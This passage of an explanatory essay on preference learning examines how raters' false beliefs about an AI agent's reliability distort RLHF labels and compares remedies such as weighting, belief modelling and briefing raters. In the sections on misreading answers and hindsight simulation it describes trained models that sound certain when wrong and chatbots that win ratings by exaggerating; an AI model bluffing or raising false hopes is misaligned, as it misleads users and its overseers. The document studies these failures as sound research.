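Suppose the raters are 50 software engineers and 50 shop owners, and that 40 of the engineers and 10 of the shop owners know the agent's success rate. Dropping the uninformed raters leaves four engineers for every shop owner. To restore the original mix, we can weight each remaining rater by the inverse of their group's chance of being informed. Engineers get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and shop owners get 1/0.2 = 5, so each group again counts as 50 people. If 20% of the informed engineers and 70% of the informed shop owners prefer that the agent act, the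 unweighted share for acting is 30%. The weighted share is 45%, which is what the original mix of people would have produced if everyone had been informed.

For the weights to work, every group must contain some informed people, and those people must want the same things as the uninformed people they represent. The example of the 100 raters meets neither condition. None of the sixty who dislike questions knows the true rate, so their probability of being informed is zero, and their weight, 1 divided by that probability, is undefined. Weighting on age or occupation instead does not help, because every informed rater values asking at 5, so the forty's labels favour asking by 7 whatever weights the developer uses.

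Having very few informed raters in a group is nearly as bad as having none. If just one of the sixty knew the true rate, that person would get a weight of 60, and the agent's behaviour would depend on their one choice. There is a 73% chance that this rater picks acting, in which case acting scores 0.4 above asking. Otherwise, acting scores about 8 below.

In *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, Ahlstrom-Vij advises researchers studying political opinion to set the bar for being "informed" high enough to be plausible but not so high that very few people pass. He also warns that extreme weights have a disproportionate influence. In his example, which uses 34,366 people from a British election survey, about 46% count as informed, so both groups are large. A developer's raters may not divide so evenly. A lenient cut-off on the calibration test keeps misinformed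 raters in, while a strict one may leave nobody to represent the groups in which they are common.

The findings of Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that demographic weights would often achieve little anyway. The two halves of the PluriHarms raters had similar personal traits but judged harm differently. Because those traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, weights based on them would be nearly equal and would leave most of the gap in harm ratings in place.

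### Predicting what people would prefer if informed

Political scientists have tried to work out what uninformed people would want if they knew more, instead of excluding them. *The Impact of Information Effects* (Althaus, 2003) traces the problem to the question of how to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests. Marx and Burke thought a group's interests were objective, whatever its members said they wanted, while others, including Rousseau, thought interests could not be separated from people's expressed wishes. More recent writers define interests as "fully informed" or "enlightened" preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew enough. This is close to the idea of an informed preference, though some versions demand much more. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whom Althaus quotes, includes what people would know after living through the results of each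 choice. A rater who met her standard would know what it is like to lose a database, as well as how often it happens.

To estimate enlightened preferences, researchers first give people a test of factual knowledge. They then fit a statistical model that relates each person's opinion to their knowledge and their traits, such as age, income and education. Applied to the choice between acting and asking, a simple version would be

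P(act) = F(a + bK + cX + dKX)

K is the person's knowledge, from 0 to 1, X is a trait, and F is an S-shaped function such as the logistic. The last term matters because information may change people's choices in different directions. For example, learning the agent's record might make shop owners more cautious and engineers less so. Finally, the researchers set K to 1 for everyone, leave the traits unchanged, and use the model to predict what each person would choose. This keeps uninformed shop owners in the count, using the choices they would be expected to make if informed.

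In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels applied this method to six American presidential elections, using surveys taken after each one. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the model's prediction for a fully informed voter with the same traits. In *How smart is the American voter?*, he later described these votes as about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

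Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) found a similar problem in policy surveys from 1988 and 1992. Because political knowledge was low and unevenly spread, the surveys often misrepresented the mix of views in society.

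The estimated effects of informing voters are only sometimes large enough to change a result. Ahlstrom-Vij cites simulations in which informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish elections. In his own model of Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, the minority for remaining became a majority.

Developers have one advantage over political scientists, which is that a calibration test measures the relevant belief directly. Political knowledge tests typically cover such things as who holds which office, so researchers have to assume that people who know this also know the facts that matter to the issue. Ahlstrom-Vij gives the example of a woman who wants harsh sentences because she thinks they reduce crime. A quiz on the names of ministers would not show whether she is right about that.

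The main objection to enlightened preferences is that well-informed people may differ from others in ways that nobody has measured. Two voters can have the same age, income and education, but one follows politics closely because she already has strong opinions or finds arguments easier to understand. The model attributes the whole difference in their votes to knowledge. People who know about AI failures may be unusual in the same way. A shop owner might know an agent's record because an earlier agent wiped her stock list, which would also have made her more afraid of failure. The model would then predict that other shop owners, once informed, would be as afraid as she is.

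This can go badly wrong, as with the 100 raters. If the developer doesn't measure how much people dislike being asked, the model learns only that informed raters choose asking. It predicts that the sixty would do so too, although they would choose acting 73% of the time, so it repeats the error that filtering made. Measuring the dislike doesn't help either, because the raters who have it are exactly the misinformed ones. The model fits the labels equally well whether it attributes the choice to act to the belief, the dislike or any mixture of the two.

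The method would work if some of the sixty already knew the agent's record. If 12 did, they would choose acting about 73% of the time, and the model could predict that the other 48 would do the same if they knew the record. Inverse-probability weighting would also work by giving each of the 12 a weight of 5, although an estimate from so few people would be rough. If none of the raters knew the record, the developer could tell some of them the true rate. Otherwise, the developer has to work out how much of the sixty's choice was due to their belief, using what they believed when they chose.

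## The case for inferring what raters want from what they believe

A developer who drops misinformed raters removes their errors but also loses information about what they want. The developer can instead keep every label and treat it as a choice about the situation the rater believed they were judging. In the database example, a rater chose acting in the belief that it had a 95% chance of success, and the developer has to work out what that rater would choose at the true rate of 60%.

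The correction depends on how strongly the belief affects the choice. Suppose that raters who believe the rate is 95% choose acting 97% of the time, which implies that they value acting 3.5 above asking, measured in log-odds. Other raters with the same values believe the rate is 85% and choose acting 62% of the time, a gap of 0.5. The 10-point difference in belief therefore changes the gap by 3, or 0.3 per percentage point. The true rate is 60%, which is 25 points below 85%, so at that rate the gap would be 0.5 − 7.5 = −7. Raters who knew the true rate would also have valued asking 7 above acting, but there were none in this example.

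The same arithmetic works for the sixty raters in the earlier example who over-trusted the agent and also hated being asked. Lowering the rate by 35 points cuts acting's lead from 11.5 to 1. This recovers the preference that filtering and the enlightened-preference method both missed.

The calculation needs two things that the label leaves out, which are what the rater believed and how beliefs turn into choices.

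### Learning goals from mistaken behaviour

Researchers first studied this problem with people's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer people's goals from what they do, and usually assumes that they act optimally apart from random slips. That assumption fails for someone with a false belief, who will make the same mistake every time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead used a program that compares many possible combinations of tastes, beliefs and degrees of impatience. The program calculates how plausible each combination is, based on how likely a person with it would be to behave as observed.

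In one case, someone takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that has closed. The walker may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed, or may have gone the long way to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. Forty people wrote their own explanations of this route, and the three most common kinds were the three that the program scored highest. The program's inferences about other people therefore seem similar to ours, but we can't check whether they were right in this case because the walker was imaginary.

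Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, learned people's beliefs first and then used them to interpret their aims. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The researchers knew which of nine sites each player was aiming for, so they could attribute systematic mistakes to a misunderstanding of the game. Their program found a version of the game's physics in which the players' moves would have made sense, and it ran more slowly than the real game. Whenever a player pressed a key, the program used this version to infer where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would take it there in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Correcting a label likewise keeps the person's aim and replaces the belief.

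Knowing the players' goals made inferring their beliefs much easier. Reddy and colleagues point out that with only one known task, any behaviour could be explained by a belief that every key leads straight to the target. Using several tasks rules this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the player's behaviour in all of them. In a simulated grid, a method that estimated goals and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than one that had learned the beliefs beforehand.

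Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, studied a setting closer to preference-based training, in which people gave feedback on a robot's behaviour. Their method jointly infers what a person wants and what they believe about the robot. They tested it in simulation and with users whose beliefs were biased by the robot's appearance. They report that it recovered the users' true preferences where earlier methods could have misread them completely. A belief about a robot based on its looks is a capability belief, much like a rater's belief that a fluent coding agent must be reliable.

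### Judging unfinished work

When a rater compares two segments of an agent's work that stop before the outcome, the developer needs a formula for how people judge unfinished work. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, by Marklund and Van Roy, compares three such formulas. Each one scores the segments, and the scores go into the usual logistic formula.

In one example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. In segment A it takes one step left, to the edge of a grid, and in segment B it takes two steps towards the treasure. A rater who knows that the edge is a dead end prefers B, but one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A.

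A row of seven cells, with the robot in the second and the treasure in the seventh, shows how the formulas differ. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, and the treasure adds 10. In the table, r is the reward for a step, Q\* is the value of an action and V\* is the value of a state, both assuming the robot acts optimally from then on. V(s_T) is the reward the rater expects after the segment's last state.

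| Score | Formula | Rater who knows the edge is a dead end | Rater who thinks the grid wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s,a) | A: −1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)] | A: −2, B: 0 | A: 0, B: −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T) | A: 3, B: 5 | A: 8, B: 5 |

Some researchers call the second score, with its sign reversed, "regret". The partial return is higher for A whatever the rater believes, so it cannot explain why two people with the same goal disagree. The other two scores both predict each rater's choice but lead the developer to different conclusions about what the rater wants.

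Suppose the rater wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, and picks A. If the developer uses cumulative advantage and assumes that the rater understands the grid, the developer must conclude that the rater likes the robot to move left at the edge. The robot then learns to push against the wall. With the bootstrapped return, the developer fits two functions to the labels, a reward r and an expectation V. The rater's high expectations for the left edge go into V, so the developer can discard V and train the robot on r in the real grid.

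Marklund and Van Roy prove an Alignment Theorem that states when this separation works. It has two axioms:

- Some reward function expresses what the person wants over the whole future, including when the future is uncertain.
- The person has some picture of how things will continue, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the whole future that they imagine following from it.

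If both axioms hold, some pair of functions (r, V) accounts for the person's choices between segments, and the r in any such pair expresses what the person really wants. The future the person imagines can be completely wrong, as long as the starting point stops mattering in the long run. This excludes a rater who thinks that one bad command will leave the company worse off forever. The paper gets around some violations of the second axiom by adding fictitious states and actions to the model.

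The paper's simulations use two artificial raters who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knows that walls are solid, and the other thinks the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the reward from about 15,000 comparisons of short segments, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it recovered the same reward from both raters. Learning was slower when the raters' expectations differed more from state to state, and faster when both segments ended in the same state, because the expectations then cancelled out.

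These artificial raters chose by the same formula that the learner assumed, so the simulations show that a learner can undo this kind of false belief if people judge by bootstrapped return. They don't show that people judge that way. The paper also shows that if people judge by cumulative advantage and are wrong about the environment, none of the three formulas reliably recovers what they want. Dandekar and colleagues' model also uses advantages, which it bases on raters' beliefs about the agent, so a developer would need to find out which formula describes real raters.

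In the database example, both segments stop before anything has succeeded or failed, so under the bootstrapped return V accounts for the whole gap of 3.5. The developer avoids the false conclusion that acting is good in itself, but learns nothing about how much the rater minds a broken database. To learn that, the developer has to show raters some work whose outcome they can see.

### When the rater misreads the answer

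A rater can also be wrong about the output itself, as with the robot hand that only seemed to be holding a ball. Lang and Forré work out what a developer can learn from such a rater if the developer knows how the rater perceives outputs. They describe each output by its features, such as whether it is correct. A function they call the ontology gives the true strength of each feature in an output, and a feature belief function gives the strength the rater perceives. The output's true value is the sum of its features' true strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater likes that feature. The rater's score is the same sum, calculated with the perceived strengths.

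Suppose answers differ in whether they are correct and whether they sound certain. A rater assumes that every certain-sounding answer is correct and every hedged one is wrong, and gives the certain-sounding answers a 6 and the hedged ones a 0.

| Answer | True features (correct, certain) | Features the rater perceives | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 6 |
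| Certain and wrong | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 6 |
| Hedged and right | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

An ordinary reward model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones will fit these scores perfectly by giving certainty a value of 6 and correctness a value of 0. These values imply that the rater cares only about tone, and training on them produces a model that sounds certain whether or not it is right.

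A developer who knows what the rater perceives will not draw that conclusion, but still cannot tell what the rater wants. The scores show only that correctness and certainty are worth 6 together. The rater may value correctness at 6 and certainty at 0, correctness at 0 and certainty at 6, or correctness at 5 and certainty at 1. A certain but wrong answer has only certainty, so its true value could be 0, 6, 1 or any other number.

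Lang and Forré call what remains unknown the ambiguity, and give a formula for it:

Ambiguity = Λ(ker E ∩ V)

V is the set of likes and dislikes that the developer considers possible, not the V in the previous formulas. E turns a rater's likes and dislikes into the scores the rater would give. Its kernel, ker E, contains every change in likes and dislikes that leaves all the scores the same, such as raising the value of correctness by 1 and lowering that of certainty by 1 in the example. Λ, the ontology, turns each change into its effect on the true value of outputs. The change in the example makes certain but wrong answers worth 1 less and hedged but right ones worth 1 more.

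If no such change affects the true value of any output, the ambiguity is zero, the belief model is "complete", and the developer can recover what the rater wants. In this example, one certain-sounding answer is enough if the rater learns it is wrong. The rater then perceives (0, 1), so the score is the value of certainty alone. If that score is 1, correctness must be worth 5, so a hedged but correct answer is worth 5 and a certain but wrong one is worth 1. The developer can correct all the earlier scores, even though the rater is still mistaken about the answers behind them.

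In a similar example from the paper, an evaluator overlooks a security hole in some code, so their scores are compatible with liking security holes. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does spot a hole removes the ambiguity. But if a rater never notices a certain kind of flaw, their scores contain no information about how much they would mind it.

The developer can also reduce the ambiguity by ruling out some preferences in advance. If it assumes the rater places no value on tone, it can infer that correctness is worth 6 without revealing any errors. This assumption is slightly wrong for a rater who values tone at 1, and badly wrong for one who cares mostly about tone.

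The two-feature example also shows a limit of adding up the values of features. Many people like an answer that sounds certain when it is right and dislike it when it is wrong, and no single value for certainty can express both. The developer would have to add "certain and wrong" as a third feature. Lang and Forré suggest extending the theory to values that don't simply add up.

### Using one model to imitate the rater's blind spots

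Nobody can list every feature that matters to a rater, or write down what the rater perceives in each of a million answers. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models for both jobs. One capable model processes an output, and its internal activity serves as the list of true features. A second model should represent only what the rater would notice. It could be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or a less capable version from partway through training.

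The developer then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the rater's scores from the second model's internal activity, and applies that formula to the first model's internal activity. In the two-feature example, the second model would represent a wrong answer that sounds certain as correct, as the rater does, so the formula would not attribute the whole score to tone. The models are adequate if they can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true belief model can and leave no ambiguity, even if they don't match the rater's own concepts exactly.

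The proposal is theoretical, and its authors call imitating the rater's beliefs its most speculative part. A model told to think like a person may change what it writes without changing what it represents internally. They cite research in which the truth of a statement could sometimes be read from a model's internal activity even when its output was false. If the second model still detects the error that the rater missed, the method gives the same result as an ordinary reward model, which learns that the rater likes bluffing.

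A further difficulty is that the theory assumes raters give scores, while a choice between two outputs reveals only the difference between their scores. This would be harmless if the strengths of every output's features added up to the same total, but in the internal activity of large models they usually don't. How much this matters in practice is an open question.

### Two raters with the same label

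So far, the developer has known what the rater believed. If the developer has to guess, the label alone will not help, because raters with different beliefs can give the same label. The two raters who both value acting 3.5 above asking would both choose acting, but the first believes the database agent succeeds 95% of the time and values being asked at 5, while the second knows the true rate is 60% and values being asked at −5.5.

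Correcting the first rater's label is right because, at 60%, this rater would be 7 better off with an agent that asks. The second rater already knew the rate and would lose 3.5 each time the agent asked, so correcting that label would be wrong. If the developer cannot tell such raters apart and has to treat them alike, correcting every label does more total good than harm only when over-trusting raters supplied more than a third of the labels.

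No algorithm can work out what a person values from their choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for everything that turns a person's values into behaviour, including beliefs, biases and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any values, because we can always suppose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person values. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

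Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner together. By this measure, several absurd explanations are about as simple as possible. The person may value nothing and just happen to behave this way, or may value doing whatever they do. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the many particular ways people go wrong. For any sensible explanation, there is also another of nearly the same length in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses badly. In the database example, this is a rater who wants the database destroyed and keeps picking the option they think will save it.

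They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Evans and colleagues' program agreed with their forty volunteers, which fits this view.

Developers can still make some inferences despite this result, because they can safely assume that raters want databases to survive. If they also assume that raters weigh the chances sensibly, they can rule out the absurd explanations. But they still can't distinguish between the two raters who chose acting, because both are sensible and differ only in that one has a false belief and the other an unusual dislike of questions.

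Some economists are more optimistic about learning both beliefs and preferences from behaviour. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) study people who make a series of decisions over time, and show that in their model the choices reveal both what people expect and what they prefer. They apply the model to American survey data on women's decisions about paid work. Their method starts from how often people make each choice in each situation, and a preference dataset of one-off comparisons between unrelated outputs would provide much less of that information.

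### Asking raters what they expect

The simplest way to find out what raters believe is to ask them. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, notes that the choices economists observe may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists commonly handle this by assuming what people expect, but he argues for measuring expectations directly, as probabilities. A developer could measure raters' expectations by adding a question to the comparison, such as "How likely is the agent to make this change without damaging the database?" The first rater would answer 95% and the second 60%, and the developer would know which label to correct.

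The reward model can use the answers directly. If q is a rater's stated probability, the chance that the rater chooses acting is

P(acting) = σ(q·r(success) + (1 − q)·r(failure) − r(asking))

The developer estimates from the labels how much raters value success, failure and asking, using the success rate q that each rater believes the agent has. The developer then trains the agent on those values, using the true success rate.

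A developer can't correct a label from the rater's stated belief alone. Lowering the first rater's believed chance of success from 95% to 60% reduces the gap of 3.5 by 0.35 times the difference in value between success and failure. That difference is 30 for this rater, so the gap falls to −7 and the label reverses. For a rater who only mildly minds failure, with a difference of 5, the gap would fall to 1.75 and acting would still be better. To learn how much a rater minds failure, the developer needs comparisons in which the rater's belief varies, for example because some databases look harder to change than others.

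Close decisions are the most informative about what raters want. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses how many yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty an observer must see to learn how people trade off one kind of mistake against another. It finds that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. In the database example, the two mistakes are damaging the database and interrupting someone needlessly. The first rater should want the agent to act if its success rate is above 83%, and the second if it is above 48%. On a harder change that both raters give a 70% chance of success, the first would choose acting about 2% of the time and the second almost always.

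One-sided labels contain much less information. The sixty raters who hated being asked valued acting 11.5 above asking, so all sixty would almost certainly choose acting. With a gap of only 5, all sixty would still choose acting about two times in three. After correction to the true rate, a gap of 11.5 becomes 1 in favour of acting, and a gap of 5 becomes 5.5 in favour of asking. To measure the gap, the developer would have to find changes that these raters expect to succeed about 57% of the time, because they would then be undecided.

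Another option is to show finished work, which leaves little for the rater to guess. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a long segment can stand in for a gamble, because the share of time the agent spends in each state acts like a probability. A developer could show ten finished changes, six successful and four failed, alongside ten times the agent asked first. Both raters value the changes at −20, but the first values the questions at 50 and the second values them at −55. The first would therefore choose the questions and the second the changes, and neither choice would depend on how reliable they think the agent is.

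A rater may also report one belief and act on another. If the sixty act on a belief of 95% but report 100%, the developer will subtract 12 instead of 10.5 and wrongly conclude that they want to be asked. The same error would make no practical difference for the first rater, who prefers asking by a wide margin. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a similar result from simulations in which artificial people underestimate how often their moves in a grid will go astray, and the learner doesn't account for this. The error in the inferred reward depended more closely on how far people's behaviour departed from the learner's predictions than on how wrong their beliefs were.

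Collecting more labels does not necessarily make up for a wrong account of raters' beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error in a reward learned from comparisons when part of the situation is hidden. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but another is proportional to the error in the method's own estimates of what was hidden. A developer who assigns the wrong beliefs to raters faces a similar problem, although the estimates in the paper are not raters' beliefs.

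The experiments with people involved far simpler beliefs than people hold when they judge a general-purpose AI model. Reddy and colleagues described what players believed about the physics of Lunar Lander with at most seven numbers. A rater comparing two research reports may have views on how well the model does arithmetic, quotes sources, remembers instructions and admits ignorance, and a developer cannot ask about all of these at every comparison. Measuring beliefs is most practical where one belief clearly matters most, such as a belief about an agent's success rate at a risky task. But a developer that has measured the success rate, and is already asking raters to guess it, could also just tell them what it is.

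## The case for informing raters before they choose

If raters know the agent's true success rate when they choose, the developer doesn't have to work out afterwards how a false belief affected their labels. In the database example, the over-trusting rater learns that the agent succeeds at 60% of such changes, not 95%, and chooses the option where the agent asks. The developer can train on that label without weighting it, correcting it or modelling how the rater thinks.

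Informing raters also leaves the choice to them. Of the sixty over-trusting raters who also hated being asked, about 73% will still choose acting once they know the true failure rate, and the dataset will then reflect their own stated dislike of questions. If a rater knows that the agent fails 40% of the time and still wants it to act, the developer has little ground to overrule that choice.

### Describing the agent and showing it at work

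The simplest method is a written briefing. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that it cover gaps in the agent's training data, the developer's forecast of the agent's strengths and weaknesses, and limits that a rater wouldn't guess, such as a car's inability to turn as sharply as most. They warn that this works only if raters can understand the information, which may take technical knowledge. A rater who reads that an agent saw few database changes in training still has to guess how often it will fail, so a success rate for that kind of change is easier to use.

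They also recommend showing raters what the agent currently does. After raters label a batch of comparisons, the developer trains the agent on those labels, and raters watch the updated agent attempt some new tasks before labelling the next batch. The only extra step is running the current agent, which the developer can do at any stage of training. In their driving study, watching a single video changed people's labels, but the researchers had picked one video of competent driving and one of crashes. The study didn't test whether watching typical runs makes raters' beliefs more accurate.

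Watching runs is a slow way to learn a success rate. Suppose a rater believes the 95% figure as firmly as if they had seen 19 successes in 20 attempts. After 20 typical runs, 12 of them successful, the rater's estimate is still 78%, and they choose acting 15% of the time. It takes 120 runs to bring the estimate down to 65%. With only five runs each, about 8% of raters would see only successes. Telling raters a figure based on thousands of tests avoids these problems if they believe it, and a few runs can then show them what a failure looks like.

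### Training raters or rewording the question

Raters may know the relevant facts and still not use them in the way the reward model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose without changing what they want. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. They gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost 1 per move. They then compared short stretches of driving. The researchers tried to make some participants judge by partial return, the points scored within the stretch, and others by regret, which measures how far the van's decisions fell short of the best available.

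In one experiment, participants saw the relevant figure beside each stretch, though nobody told them to use it. In others, they learned to calculate it and practised with feedback. The smallest intervention changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule without and with each intervention.

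| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Figure shown beside each stretch | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, then comparisons in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then comparisons in a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The result for displayed figures has the best support, with about 40 people in each group. The other experiments had nine or ten per group, and the significance tests counted every choice as a separate observation, so the smaller differences are less certain than they look. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, rewording the question did not significantly change how often choices matched the intended rule.

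These experiments changed how people applied rewards they already knew, and did not involve beliefs about AI. But participants used a figure that appeared beside the comparison, so raters may also make more use of a success rate printed next to the two segments than of one in a document they read on their first day.

Training raters is more tiring than informing them. Participants who learned the regret rule and then switched to a new game found it harder to stay focused than those who learned partial return, and their choices came no closer to the rule. Training can also teach people to give answers they don't fully accept. Those trained on partial return in the original game rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7, yet three-quarters of their choices followed it. A developer could train raters to prefer that an agent ask whenever it might fail, but the consistent labels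 would reflect the developer's preference. Telling raters how often the agent fails leaves them free to disagree about what it should do.

Even accurate information about the training process can change how raters answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were teaching a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. This could become more likely if raters label in repeated rounds and see how their choices change the agent. A rater who wants more caution might choose the option where the agent asks, even when they would be happy for it to act.

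### Showing consequences before asking for a label

Raters who already know the outcome don't have to predict it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the paper's main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who can't see the products' features and wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. With hindsight simulation, the shopper decides what to buy, an AI model simulates the result, and the evaluator gives feedback only after learning whether the product met the requirement. The simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so exaggeration can't improve it.

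For the main results, the AI model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcomes and also stood in for the human evaluator. The researchers collected 11,000 preference labels for each of three kinds of advice. They then recruited 200 people to try shopping chatbots trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants chatted, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it. Afterward, everyone rated the service again.

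| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before buyers learned the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 shows that people can judge the same conversation very differently once they know the outcome. But the training labels came from an AI model, so the study did not test how much hindsight improves human raters' labels.

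Showing each rater a single outcome can also lead the reward model to score the worse action higher. In the database example, 60% of raters would see the change succeed, and nearly all of them would choose acting. The other 40% would see it fail and choose asking. With about 60% of the labels favouring acting, the reward model would score it 0.4 above asking, although asking is better by 7 on average. This happens because each outcome produces one label, even though a failure leaves the user 25 worse off than asking and a success leaves them only 5 better off. The problem is smaller in Liang and colleagues' shopping task, where the loss from a bad purchase is about as large as the gain from a good one. In the database case, showing raters a set of ten finished changes, six successful and four failed, would avoid the problem.

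### Better judgement or less trust

Some interventions only nudge people to be more careful, without giving them new facts. To tell whether a nudge has improved people's judgement, a developer has to check how they respond to the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. If they reject more of both, they may simply trust the AI less.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran such a test with 400 crowdworkers. Each participant answered two hard questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was right about half the time. The researchers randomly assigned people to see plain advice, advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or an argument for an answer without the answer itself. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

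| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed. Highlighting mostly lowered trust. People followed both right and wrong advice less often, although the drop for right advice could have been due to chance.

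On a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, no version significantly improved the ratio. When people had to finish the advised calculation themselves, the share who moved at all towards unhelpful estimates fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards helpful ones also fell, from 91% to 67%.

The reminder worked on the law questions, but it may not work as well for raters. Participants saw it only a few times, whereas a rater might see it a thousand times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore repeated warnings.

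A general loss of trust can also make some labels worse. Suppose raters believe the agent succeeds on 95% of all databases, when it succeeds on 95% of small practice ones and 60% of large live ones. A warning that lowers their estimate to 75% for all databases makes asking look better in both cases. The labels for live databases improve, but the labels for practice databases, which were right, are now wrong. Telling raters both success rates would make both sets of labels right.

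Practice with a system may help raters more than a warning would. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices who had AI assistance during training were later better at telling its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones than novices who trained without it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes intervening only when a person's trust is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. For raters, that could mean briefing only those who fail a calibration test. But a developer who showed failures to trusting raters and successes to sceptical ones would be choosing evidence for its effect on them, which is hard to distinguish from manipulation.

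### Informing raters or steering them

According to Dandekar and colleagues, demonstrations inform raters if they are representative of what the agent currently does, including its failures. A developer who instead picks demonstrations to push labels in a preferred direction, for instance by hiding the ways the agent fails, is manipulating raters.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first ten were unrepresentative, since in a random order they would all have been correct only about 5% of the time. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very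 experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All the readers saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop those suggestions caused.

Raters see only the runs the developer shows them, so they can't tell whether those runs are typical. An outside auditor with the full log could check. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and the developer presents 50 supposedly random runs with 45 successes, the auditor can calculate that a random sample would be this good less than once in 100,000 draws. It would be better still for the auditor to select the runs that raters see. The log has to include abandoned and repeated attempts, because otherwise the developer could rerun each failed task until the agent succeeded and log only the success. The auditor also has to check that the runs come from the kind of task that raters are judging.

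Even showing raters typical runs can change more than their beliefs. A video that lingers on a distraught customer may make raters more afraid of failure, even if they learn nothing about how often it happens. To detect this, the developer could brief a random half of the raters and then have everyone compare some outputs where the agent's reliability is irrelevant. If the two halves choose differently, the briefing has probably changed something besides their beliefs about reliability. A calibration test on tasks the briefing did not cover would show whether those beliefs have become more accurate.

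### Raters who don't use the briefing

People often use information about AI poorly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining an AI's decisions doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sometimes explanations increase trust in wrong recommendations. Similarly, a rater who reads that the agent succeeds 60% of the time may forget the figure, or watch a fluent performance and decide that the figure doesn't apply.

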